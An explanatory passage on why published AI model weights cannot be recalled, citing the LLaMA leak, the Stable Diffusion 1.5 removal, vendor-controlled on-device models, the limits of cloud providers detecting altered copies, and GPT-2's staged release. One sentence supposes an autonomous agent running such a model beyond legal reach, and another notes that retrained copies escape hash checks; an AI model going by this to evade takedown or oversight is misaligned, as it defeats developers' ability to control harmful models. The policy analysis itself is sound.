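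A model hub can take down weights in minutes, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. In March 2023, somebody leaked Meta's LLaMA model through a file-sharing network about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies continued to circulate. When the company Runway removed its widely used image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, other users' copies remained available there.

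Taking down weights still has some effect, because programs that download the model by name stop working until their developers find another copy, and some won't bother to look. The model's developer can also change the license or threaten to sue, which may persuade established companies to stop using the model. These steps are unlikely to persuade a criminal group, and an agent acting on its own has no assets to lose in court.

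Vendors can more easily withdraw models that they install themselves. Google can replace or remove Gemini Nano through Chrome, and Apple can do the same with its models in a system update. Both companies control the program that manages the weights, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model usually has no connection to the machines that run it.

Cloud companies could refuse to run a model found to be dangerous. They could recognize an exact copy by its hash, but to recognize a compressed or slightly retrained version, they would have to test its behavior or compare its weights with the original's. Either check would require access to customers' private files, and neither would cover computers that people own themselves.

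A developer therefore has to take most precautions before publication. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, to look for misuse before publishing the largest. This resembles a staged rollout, except that the developer can't undo any stage. A developer can also offer a model only as a hosted service for some months before publishing its weights. If serious problems appear in that time, the developer can still switch the model off.
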